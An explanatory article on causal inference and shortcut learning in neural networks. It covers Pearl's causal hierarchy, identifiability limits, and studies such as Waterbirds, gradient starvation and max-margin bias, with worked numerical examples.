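# Can gradient-trained models learn causal structure, or only correlational shortcuts?

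## What it means for a network to learn causal structure

The causal structure of a system describes which of its parts change which others. A heater changes the temperature of a room, while a thermometer only registers it. A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets using examples. Much of that training consists of predicting the label of an image or the next word in a text. Good prediction does not necessarily require causal knowledge. A thermometer reading predicts a room's temperature very well, even though heating the thermometer does not warm the room. Networks trained on prediction may still learn causal structure, or they may rely on cues that merely accompany the right answer. The difference matters most when somebody acts on a prediction or when circumstances change.

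Answering this question requires more exact terms for cause and effect than everyday speech provides. Most of these terms come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from variable A to variable B means that changing A directly changes B. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the graph, since adding an intermediate step turns one arrow into two. A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and from noise, meaning all the influences that the graph leaves out.

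The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a noise-free model of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter and zero otherwise. The flame determines how well done the meat is. Each equation runs only from causes to effect.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, which fixes the flame at "low" regardless of the knob and the igniter. In the model, "flame = low" replaces the equation for the flame, the arrows into the flame disappear, and every other equation stays the same. The meat now comes out rare, and the gas level stays where the knob put it. Randomised drug trials work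 the same way, because a coin flip decides who takes the drug and a patient's education or health insurance no longer affects it.

Trials assign treatments at random because of confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the phase of the moon as an example. It affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate, but lighting a harbour with floodlights would not change its tides.

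### Seeing, doing and what would have happened

Pearl arranged questions about a system on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung has questions about seeing, such as how observing X should change beliefs about Y. The middle rung has questions about doing, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The top rung has counterfactual questions about what would have happened, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

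Questions about the same system can have very different answers on each rung. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) models a disease to which a quarter of the population is naturally resistant. Of the resistant people, 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Physicians give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of those without it. Among resistant patients, everyone who takes the drug survives, compared with 70% of those who don't take it. Among patients without resistance, nobody who takes the drug survives, compared with 30% of those who don't take it.

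In this population's records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not take it. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. Resistance is the confounder, because it causes the high blood pressure that leads to a prescription and also keeps patients alive. About 74% of the treated patients are resistant, compared with 5% of the untreated.

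Of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have lived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues derive this counterfactual result from the equations. No experiment could measure it, because the same patients cannot also be observed with treatment. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* describes the difference between counterfactual questions and those an experiment can answer as one of direction in time.

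According to this 2026 paper, interventional questions concern the results of a possible action, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred.

A network trained on these records to predict survival would arrive at the 74% and the 32%. Those are the right numbers for an insurer who wants to know which patients will live, but a health minister who used them to decide whether to hand out the drug would kill people. More data of the same kind would not help the minister. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from a lower rung almost never determine the answers on a higher one.

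### Graphs that observation cannot tell apart

Observational data are records of a system left alone, and interventional data are records of it after an intervention. Observational data carry some causal information in the form of conditional independences. Two variables are independent conditional on a third if someone who knows the third learns nothing about one from the other.

In a chain, X → Y → Z, X affects Z through Y. For example, a grill's knob affects the gas level, which affects the flame. The knob setting predicts the flame, but it adds no information once the gas level is known. In a fork, X ← Y → Z, Y is a confounder that affects both X and Z, as the moon affects both the tides and the amount of light at night. As in the chain, X and Z are correlated overall but not among cases with the same Y.

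A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, like Y in X → Y ← Z, and it behaves the opposite way. Knowing its value makes its independent causes informative about each other. For example, the gas level and the igniter both affect a stove's flame but are independent of each other. A cook who sees no flame and knows that the gas is on can conclude that nobody pressed the igniter.

The chain, the reversed chain, and the fork therefore imply the same conditional independences, so independence tests on observational data cannot distinguish them. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. No other graph on three variables is equivalent to the collider. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013) states the general theorem that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other.

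Two variables cannot form a collider, so X → Y and Y → X are always equivalent. For example, in model A, X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y equals 0.8X plus independent normal noise of variance 0.36. Model B swaps the roles, so Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and X equals 0.8Y plus noise of variance 0.36. In A, the variance of Y is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and its covariance with X is 0.8. The same calculation gives X a variance of 1 and the same covariance in B. Means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models produce data with the same distribution.

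| | Model A (X → Y) | Model B (Y → X) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean of X in cases where Y happens to be 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean of X after do(Y = 2) | 0 | 1.6 |
| Mean of Y after do(X = 2) | 1.6 | 0 |

Setting Y to 2 in model A overrides the equation for Y and does not affect X. In model B, it changes the mean of X to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because Y appears in the equation for X.

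Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, prove that for any linear model with normal noise in which X causes Y, there is a model in which Y causes X that has the same distribution. For example, if X has variance 1 and Y equals 2X plus noise of variance 1, the reversed model gives Y a variance of 5 and computes X as 0.4Y plus noise of variance 0.2. Normal noise matters because the direction can be recovered under some other assumptions about the noise or the equations.

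### What gradient descent does with such data

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights in the direction that lowers its error. The error, or loss, measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers in the training data. The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and predicts X as w times Y. On data from model A, its average squared error is 1 − 1.6w + w². At w = 0 the slope is −1.6, so increasing w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.16, then to 0.288, and then in ever smaller steps towards 0.8, where the error reaches its minimum of 0.36. All of these numbers are the same on data from model B, so the training error can't be used to distinguish the two models. In both cases, the trained network predicts X = 1.6 when Y = 2. If someone then sets Y to 2, this prediction is, on average, right in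 model B and too high by 1.6 in model A.

Bell and Wang point out that, for larger networks, infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one training finds. Some of those functions rely on cues that will stop being predictive.

The Waterbirds data set isolates the problem in image classification. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test images split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds. The bird is the core feature, the cue that determines the answer even when circumstances change. The background is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the answer in training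 but not later. The change in mixture between training and test images is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is later used on.

Researchers score such classifiers by their accuracy on the combination of bird and background they get wrong most often. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), standard training reached 73.8% on this measure when a small share of the training images showed birds on the "wrong" background, but only 38.4% when none did. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports similar figures for standard training, 74.9% and 33.4%.

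There is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut by its results: it does well on new data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead uses conditional independence, defining a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature supplies during training, but adds none in deployment. This definition fits a blurred or half-hidden bird, where the background helps identify it. It fits less well when the bird alone would settle every training case and the network relies on the background anyway.

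None of these definitions mentions causes, and their terms do not match causal ones exactly. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. By that standard, the link between night light and tides is spurious, although Bell and Wang note that a model could use it to predict tides fairly well. A core feature is also not always a cause of the answer. For example, a gull's species causes its shape in a photograph, not the other way around.

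The idea that many distribution shifts are interventions connects the vocabularies. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) bases its analysis on this idea. In the Waterbirds training images, the kind of bird influences the background, because the dataset's makers chose backgrounds to match. In the test images they chose backgrounds without regard to the bird, which removes that causal arrow. Like the one-weight network in model A, a classifier that relies on the background infers a cause from an effect, and then someone sets the effect from outside. The bird's shape is also an effect of its species. It remains a good cue only because the test leaves that arrow intact, and the cue would fail for a gull painted to look like a sparrow.

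### Three claims in one question

"Learning causal structure" can mean that a network's weights encode a causal graph, that its behaviour stays correct under interventions, or that it can identify the right graph from data. Whether gradient-trained models can learn causal structure can depend on which meaning is used.

The claim about weights holds if quantities inside the network correspond to the variables of the system and affect one another as those variables do. The correspondence is easier to show. *Last Layer Re-Training* trained networks on composite images with a core part and a spurious part, then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal activity. The classifier could recover the core feature even from networks whose own accuracy had fallen to 0%. The Waterbirds networks, too, reached a worst-group accuracy of nearly 94% when tested on images without backgrounds. They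 had represented the bird but gave too much weight to the background in their final answer. These results are evidence that a network can represent a variable and still behave wrongly. Evidence of a causal graph would also have to show the right dependences between variables. To establish those, a researcher has to alter one internal quantity and check that the quantities representing its effects change while those representing its causes do not.

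A network behaves correctly under interventions if it gives the right outputs over some specified range of them, whatever its internal structure. The one-weight network gives the best available prediction for every setting of Y in model B, yet it contains nothing that could reasonably be called a graph. Success over a wide range of interventions requires far more. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain class, an agent that chooses optimally under a large enough set of shifts must have learned the causal model, in the sense that an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The proof does not show that the weights contain a graph.

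Naming the right graph is a separate skill. The network receives a table of records, perhaps from a system that was not in its training data, and returns a diagram. Training has to supply a method of inference, but not knowledge of any particular system. The diagram should also be judged by whether the available information justifies it. Given only observational records from model A, and told only that the relation is linear with normal noise, the best justified answer is a link between X and Y with no arrowhead. A network that answers "X → Y" has guessed or has used something outside the table, such as the names of the variables. A network that draws a correct diagram may also fail to use it in other tasks. It could draw the graph of the drug example correctly and still compare 74% with 32% when asked which treatment to recommend.

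## What training data can and cannot settle about causes

The one-weight network could not distinguish model A from model B. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the rungs of Pearl's ladder, shows that this kind of limit holds for any learner and any amount of data or computation.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The theorem assumes the learner has perfect knowledge of a lower rung, as if from infinitely many records. For a given structural causal model, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with it on all lower-rung questions also agrees with it on all higher-rung questions. A learner could then use any model that fits the lower-rung data to answer the higher-rung questions correctly. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, no rung collapses to a lower one.

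"Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being one. Similarly, a dart thrown at a square has probability zero of landing exactly on a given line, even though the line contains infinitely many points. One exception is a system in which a coin flip sets X and Y always copies X, where experiments settle every counterfactual. Exceptions occur only in the step from the second rung to the third. The step from seeing to doing has none, because for every model there is another that produces the same observational data but has different effects.

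Suppose one coin flip determines whether a patient receives a treatment and a second determines whether the patient recovers. In another model, patients receive the treatment only when the two coins match. They recover if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they recover only if the second lands heads and they are treated. That last case never appears in the records, because patients whose coins differ go untreated. In both models, a quarter of patients fall into each combination of treatment and recovery. But treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at one half in the first model and raise it to three quarters in the second.

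*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using topology instead of a measure on the set of models. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is small in a topological sense.

Despite the theorem, observational data can still limit the possible effects of a treatment. In the drug example from the introduction, 21.5% of all patients took the drug and survived, and 71% did not take it. If everyone took it, the 21.5% would still survive, but the records do not determine what would happen to the 71%, so survival would be between 21.5% and 92.5%. The same reasoning puts survival without the drug between 22.7% and 51.7%. The true figures, 25% and 40%, lie inside these ranges. But for any yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the range for the average effect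 is 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, so observational records alone cannot prove that the treatment has an average effect.

With additional assumptions, observational data can be enough to answer a causal question. Suppose the health minister knows that physicians prescribe according to blood pressure and nothing else that affects survival. The minister can then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure. All treated patients with high blood pressure survive, compared with about 1.6% of the other treated patients. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the population, 23.75% and 76.25%, gives the correct survival rate if everyone were treated, 25%. The calculation uses only observational records and a causal graph, but the graph cannot be determined from the records alone.

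### Expressing a causal model is not learning it

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that a neural network large enough to approximate any function is not guaranteed to learn the correct causal model, however much data it is trained on. They define a neural causal model, in which a separate network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Two variables have a hidden confounder if their networks share some of the noise.

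"The Causal-Neural Connection" proves that for every structural causal model whose observed variables have finitely many possible values, some neural causal model gives exactly the same answers to observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. It also proves that the causal hierarchy theorem applies to neural causal models. So although a correct network exists, other networks fit the observational data perfectly and give wrong answers about interventions.

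In one of their examples, a hidden factor affects both diet and blood pressure. Among people who eat many vegetables, 37.5% have high blood pressure. If everyone ate that way, 46.9% would. A neural causal model without shared noise can reproduce the observational records exactly, but it will still predict 37.5% for the case where everyone eats many vegetables.

Xia and colleagues therefore add the causal graph as a constraint on which inputs each network receives. Even the right graph may not be enough to determine an effect, so they devised a test for whether it is. Two copies of the constrained model train on the same records, one to maximize the effect of interest and the other to minimize it, while both still fit the data. The data and the graph identify the effect if both copies arrive at the same value, and leave it undetermined if they don't.

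Xia and colleagues tried this on eight small graphs with yes-or-no variables, using 10,000 records each time. In the four cases where the effect is theoretically identifiable, the gap between the two copies shrank towards zero. In the other four, it grew quickly and stayed large. One of those four has the same structure as the diet example, a direct arrow plus a hidden confounder. They also trained an ordinary model without the graph and treated its correlations as effects. It fitted the data better with more records, but got the effect right only on the one graph where correlation and effect coincide.

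Gradient descent found correct effects in these experiments when the researchers supplied a graph that made them identifiable, so it was not the obstacle. The experiments don't show that it could have found the graph itself.

### The predictive-causal gap

A network might still learn the right model by luck, or because training happens to favour it. Liu (2026) argues in *The Predictive-Causal Gap* that training for prediction instead favours the wrong representation.

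Liu divides a changing world into a "system" that the modeller cares about and an "environment" containing everything else. An encoder compresses both into a single number and is trained to predict that number's next value from its current one. If a small change in the system moves the encoder's output by a, and an equal change in the environment moves it by b, the encoder's "causal fidelity" is |a| / (|a| + |b|). This ranges from 0 for an encoder that tracks only the environment to 1 for one that tracks only the system.

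The theorem assumes linear dynamics with normal noise and an encoder that is a weighted sum, with squared weights that add up to one. Under some such dynamics, the encoder that tracks only the system does not have the lowest error. Allowing more flexible encoders cannot make it the best, because they can only lower the minimum error further. In Liu's worked example, the next state of the system is 0.05 times its current state minus 0.90 times the environment's, plus noise. The environment keeps 0.98 of its value at each step. The system-only encoder has an error of 0.174, the environment-only encoder 0.100, and the best mixture 0.074.

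Liu then trained small networks as encoders in 2,695 runs, five for each of 539 settings of the dynamics. The encoders' mean causal fidelity was 0.49, and only 2.5% of runs exceeded 0.70. Liu concludes that more data and larger models only entrench the wrong representation.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Causal fidelity measures attention to the variables the modeller chose, not knowledge of causes. In the worked example, the environment is by far the strongest cause of the system's next state. In Liu's supplement, the best encoder for predicting that state tracks the environment almost exclusively and has an error of 0.050, compared with 0.174 for the system-only encoder. The best encoder's causal fidelity would be only about 0.05.

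The training objective also rewards encoders whose output hardly varies. Liu's equations imply that the current value of the winning mixture explains only about 0.2% of the variance in its next value, while the system-only encoder explains about 92%. The mixture wins because its total variance is tiny, which keeps its prediction error small. A network that is free to scale its output can bring the error close to zero by producing nearly the same number for every input. This could explain why the networks' error was 99.3% lower than that of the best linear encoder, since Liu describes no safeguard against it. A mean fidelity of 0.49 is also about what random weights would give, since they favour neither input. Language models cannot lower their error in this way, because they predict actual words rather than a compressed number they produce themselves.

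In a further experiment with nonlinear dynamics, 55% of networks that predicted both the system and the environment represented the environment more strongly, compared with 24% of those that predicted only the system. But Liu found that only one of the 51 networks in the first group, and none of the 49 in the second, favoured the environment by more than 5%.

A model with limited capacity will use it for whatever lowers its training error, which may not include the variables its designers care about.

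### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

The data discussed so far came from systems that no one intervened on. Training data can also include records of interventions, which contain information from the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation even if the learner carried out none of the interventions itself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment by studying other people's experiments, as a student might from a textbook.

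Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. An expert program first intervenes on each variable in turn and observes the results. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions from recordings. D had no direct or indirect effect on E in any of these recordings. The researchers then let the agent act for itself in graphs where D was the strongest influence on E.

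The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched several simpler rules, including repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value and relying on correlations. In a follow-up with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had not seen in training.

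This does not contradict the hierarchy theorem. The agent used a procedure it had learned in training, but it inferred that D affects E from interventional data it collected itself, not from its training data. When the researchers allowed it only to observe at test time, this strategy was no longer enough.

A second set of experiments tested what explanations add. The agent had to pick the odd one out among objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In one version, the correct object in training was always unique in all three properties, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Explanations supplied that information. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each property, and those that learned to predict explanations mentioning texture chose by texture.

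Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three respects ever mattered. The model could apply the experimental strategy to the third only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

The causal graphs were small, the agent's inputs and actions matched the graphs' variables one for one, and the expert behaved almost perfectly. Imitation is harder when an expert acts on information that the learner cannot see, because that information becomes a confounder in the recordings. Lampinen and colleagues accept that confounding remains a problem for passive learners and expect agents that also train through their own actions to be more robust.

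### When observations and experiments disagree

The agents in the first of these tasks could rely on their own experiments. Real sources often mix experimental results with observational ones that suggest the opposite. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) built artificial worlds to test which kind of evidence a network follows.

Each world is a structural causal model with five to twelve variables. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder makes X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X increases Y. A small language model with 25.7 million parameters receives a few records from a world as context and predicts Y after X is set to a given value. Xun fitted a line through its predictions for five settings of X. A clearly upward slope counted as correct, a slope within 0.05 of zero as flat, and a clearly downward slope as reversed.

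Xun first varied the share of interventional examples in training from none to all, with observational records as context. The share of worlds with the right direction moved between 0.2 and 0.5 without a trend. The slopes steepened from 0.169 to 0.384 on average, but most kept the sign of the correlation. The networks had learned from interventions that X matters, but they took the direction of its effect from the observational records.

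In the main comparison all training queries concerned interventions, and separate networks trained with different kinds of context.

| Network size | Context | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.7 million | Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| 25.7 million | Mixed | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| 25.7 million | Interventional | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.93 billion | Mixed | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| 0.93 billion | Interventional | 14 | 33 | 3 |

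The counts are out of 50 worlds, except for the larger network with mixed context, which gave usable answers in only 44. Because the records are noisy, even a perfect line-fitter would reverse about 9% of worlds under Xun's procedure. The four reversals with interventional context are therefore no more than chance would produce.

Purely observational records do not determine the effect, so failure in that condition is expected. Failure in the mixed condition is more informative, because the context included interventional evidence and the network often relied on the correlation anyway. Xun notes that relying on the correlation usually gives the right answer in training, because most queries concern pairs of variables that are not confounded, for which correlation and effect agree.

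Xun then changed the context of the mixed-context network without retraining it. Doubling the number of interventional records did not help, but when Xun erased the observational records, the network got seven of nine worlds right and its average slope rose from −0.09 to +0.56 of the true slope. Nine worlds is a small sample, but a larger test gave a similar result. Among 37 worlds with four interventional records each, the network was correct in 31 when the context also held one observational record, 22 with two, and 17 with four. Reversals rose from one to three to eleven.

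The content of the observational records mattered, not just their presence. Of 33 worlds, 16 were correct with genuine records and 25 with records filled with zeros. Xun also copied internal activity from a run with zeroed records into a run with genuine ones. Doing this at the positions of the observational records, in the network's second and third layers, restored almost the whole slope. The trained network could therefore use interventional evidence, but the observational records prevented it from doing so.

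The results were weaker at 0.93 billion parameters. With interventional context alone, the larger network was correct in only 14 worlds and flat in 33. Reversals were still more common with mixed context (32%) than with interventional context (6%). The larger network did not tend to fail in the same worlds as the smaller one, whereas retraining the smaller network from a different random start had produced nearly the same failures. Xun used almost the same training recipe at both sizes and could not tell whether scale itself or too little training caused the flat answers.

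The figure of 41 out of 50 also needs care, because the true effect was positive in every test world, so a network that always predicted an increase would have scored 50. Training also included only positive effects, which left a bias toward predicting increases. On worlds adapted from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions, the small interventional-context network gave the wrong direction in 24 of 27 cases with a negative effect.

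Xun therefore retrained the small networks on worlds whose effects could have either sign. With interventional context, the average slope reached 0.74 of the true one on new worlds of the same kind. With mixed context, it was −0.06. The bias towards positive answers remained on the CLadder worlds. Interventional data can thus teach a network to infer causal direction from the evidence, but the skill may not carry over to unfamiliar worlds or to contexts that contain conflicting correlations.

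### Why human text is not purely observational

Many authors treat the human-written text that language models learn from as purely observational data. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, for example, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) write that such models train on "passive, static corpora" and so capture only correlations. Pearl makes the related argument that a system that optimises some property of its data without reference to the world outside them stays on the lowest rung of his ladder of causation, association.

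A passive model can still learn from experimental data, because "passive" describes how the model gets its data and "observational" describes how the data arose. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results do not become observational because somebody reads about them. Human text contains reports of clinical trials and accounts of programmers changing one line of code to see whether an error disappears. It also contains direct statements about causes, such as "smoking causes cancer," and explanations of why one experiment was more informative than another.

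Predicting such text can require knowledge from higher rungs. Suppose a medical article reports a randomised trial of the drug in the earlier example. A model needs the interventional figures, 25% and 40%, to predict the survival rates in the results section. For an article about hospital records, it needs the observational figures, 74% and 32%. The training objective is the same in both cases, and the model lowers its error by learning which figures belong to which kind of study. The hierarchy theorem still holds, because the interventional information came from the trial.

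However, reports of actions are not automatically interventional data. The prescriptions in the drug example were actions, but they depended on blood pressure, and a text may not mention how such choices were made. Instead of language models, Alaswad and colleagues recommend models that take actions as explicit inputs, but they acknowledge that these models may also learn spurious correlations from passive observational data.

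## Why gradient descent learns shortcuts first

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in every training image, yet networks rely on the background. Since the images contain enough information to identify the label without the background, this reliance must come from how training uses that information.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a standard image network on Waterbirds. During training, they regularly measured its output for landbirds on land when shown the whole image, only the bird, or only the background. The output for the background approached its final level much faster than the output for the bird. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports the same order for Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the correct answer.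 The network learns the colour quickly, and the digit's shape becomes dominant only later.

### A model with two weights

A very small model shows where the head start comes from. The label y is +1 or −1, and the core feature always equals y. The shortcut has the value 4a, where a equals y in 90% of the examples and −y in the other 10%, the reversed examples. The factor of 4 makes the shortcut conspicuous, like a background that fills most of a picture. The model computes a score,

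score = c × y + s × 4a,

and predicts the sign of the score. Training adjusts the weights c and s.

An example's margin, m, is its label times its score. A right answer has a positive margin, which grows with the model's confidence. Logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), also known as the cross-entropy loss. Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). When both weights are zero, this factor is 0.5, so the average pull is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on c and 0.5 × 4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 on s.

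With a learning rate of 0.1, one step therefore gives c = 0.05 and s = 0.16. An ordinary example then has a margin of 0.05 + 0.64 = 0.69, and a reversed one has a margin of 0.05 − 0.64 = −0.59. The model misclassifies every reversed example, although the core feature alone would classify them all correctly.

The shortcut contributes 12.8 times as much to the score as the core feature does. Its size counts twice, once in the gradient on its weight and again when the weight multiplies the feature, which gives a factor of 16. Its unreliability multiplies this by 0.8. Fazla and Hashemi prove a similar condition for a simplified kind of network. The shortcut leads early in training if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. With strengths of 16 and 1, as in the two-weight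 model, a shortcut that agreed with the label only 54% of the time would still lead after the first step.

In this model the shortcut's lead is temporary. The shortcut's weight peaks near 0.48 in fewer than 20 steps, when the reversed examples pull it down as hard as the ordinary ones pull it up. No examples pull the core weight down, so it keeps growing, and after about 100 steps the model classifies the reversed examples correctly. The shortcut's weight settles near 0.27 while the core weight grows without limit, so the shortcut's share of the score shrinks towards zero.

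Without reversed examples, nothing pushes the shortcut's weight down. Logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution, the direction of the smallest weights (by their sum of squares) that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If a always equals y, the only requirement is c + 4s ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are c = 1/17 and s = 4/17. The shortcut supplies 16/17 of the score, and the model would misclassify every reversed example. A reversed example in the training data adds the requirement c − 4s ≥ 1. The smallest weights are then c = 1 and s = 0, so the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut.

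Waterbirds contains reversed examples, yet networks trained on it still rely on the background. The two-weight model does not explain this, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Simplicity bias

The two features in the two-weight model are equally simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied features that differ in complexity. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible. A linear feature, with one class below zero and the other above, needs one piece. A "3-slab" feature, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides, needs two.

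Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on data with a linear feature and a 3-slab feature, relies almost entirely on the linear one, even though each predicts the label perfectly. The weights on the linear feature end up roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab feature, where d is the number of inputs, and the 3-slab weights barely move from their starting values. This makes sense because the outer class of a 3-slab feature has as many positive values as negative ones, so in the first step their contributions to the gradient of a single weight cancel.

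Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and the networks used only the simple one. The researchers also built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, matched so that either half was enough to determine the label. Four well-known image networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between images did not change their answers, although one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

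Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. In one data set it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several 7-slab features allowed 100%. Networks trained on all of these features reached about 95% on new data, but 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature. Simplicity bias therefore explains how a network can come to rely on a weaker feature even when the training and test data come from the same distribution, but it does not by itself explain why the network fails to learn the better feature afterwards.

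### Gradient starvation

In the two-weight model, an example's gradient shrinks as its margin grows. Once the model uses the shortcut to classify an example confidently, that example contributes little to learning any other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect in cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

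*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formalizes the idea: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The two-weight model without reversed examples meets this definition because the core feature supplies half of the score when the shortcut has size 1 but 1/17 when the shortcut has size 4. The paper proves that starvation occurs in a linear approximation of a wide network when the approximation is trained on cross-entropy and has two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled.

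One of its experiments uses points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then learned a nearly straight boundary through the gap and ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

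Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate how much a learned shortcut slows learning of the core feature. Let q be the share of examples in which the shortcut disagrees with the label. A model that uses only the shortcut does best when its score has size log((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 for q = 0.1. The gradient towards the core feature is then 4q(1 − q) times what it would be without the shortcut, or 36% for q = 0.1 and 4% for q = 0.01. Learning slows but does not stop. With an unlimited supply of examples, their networks eventually learned the core feature even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time.

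Starvation depends on how strong features are, so it can occur between two equally simple features. It also explains why a network stops learning better cues once its error is low. *Gradient Starvation* notes that this can be useful, because it stops weak and misleading features from causing overfitting. As a remedy, it proposes penalising large output scores instead of large weights. In the linear approximation, this penalty makes each example's training signal independent of what the network has learned from the others.

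### Max-margin bias

Neither explanation accounts for networks that reach almost zero training error on data with reversed examples and still follow the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found an explanation by adding noise inputs to a model like the one above. Their shortcut has size 10 and agrees with the label in 90% of the examples, the core feature always agrees with it, and the remaining 298 inputs are random numbers. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label in 10% of the examples.

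After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around one billionth, but test accuracy was below 40%. The model had memorised the noise in the reversed training examples, which let it fit them without giving up the shortcut. It failed on new reversed examples because their noise was different.

The model memorises exceptions to the shortcut instead of relying on the core feature because memorising needs smaller weights. Suppose the two-weight model has one reversed training example, and only that example has a quirk, an extra input of size 10. The max-margin weights are then about 0.09 for the core feature, 0.23 for the shortcut and 0.18 for the quirk. Their squares sum to 0.09, compared with 1 when the model uses only the core feature. The shortcut supplies about 91% of an ordinary example's score, so a new reversed example without the quirk is misclassified, with a margin of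 −0.81.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if reversed examples make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noisy inputs, and the shortcut is large enough. With many inputs, a weight pattern that matches the noise in the reversed examples raises their margins a lot and has little effect on the other examples. The result does not require the model to have more weights than training examples, a condition that other researchers had blamed for shortcuts.

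This account attributes shortcut learning to the loss function, which keeps rewarding larger margins on examples that the model already gets right. Giving every example exactly the same margin would remove that incentive. Puli and colleagues show that, in their model, only the core feature can produce equal margins when there are fewer inputs than examples. They designed losses that rise again when a margin becomes too large. These losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks without requiring labels for the shortcut.

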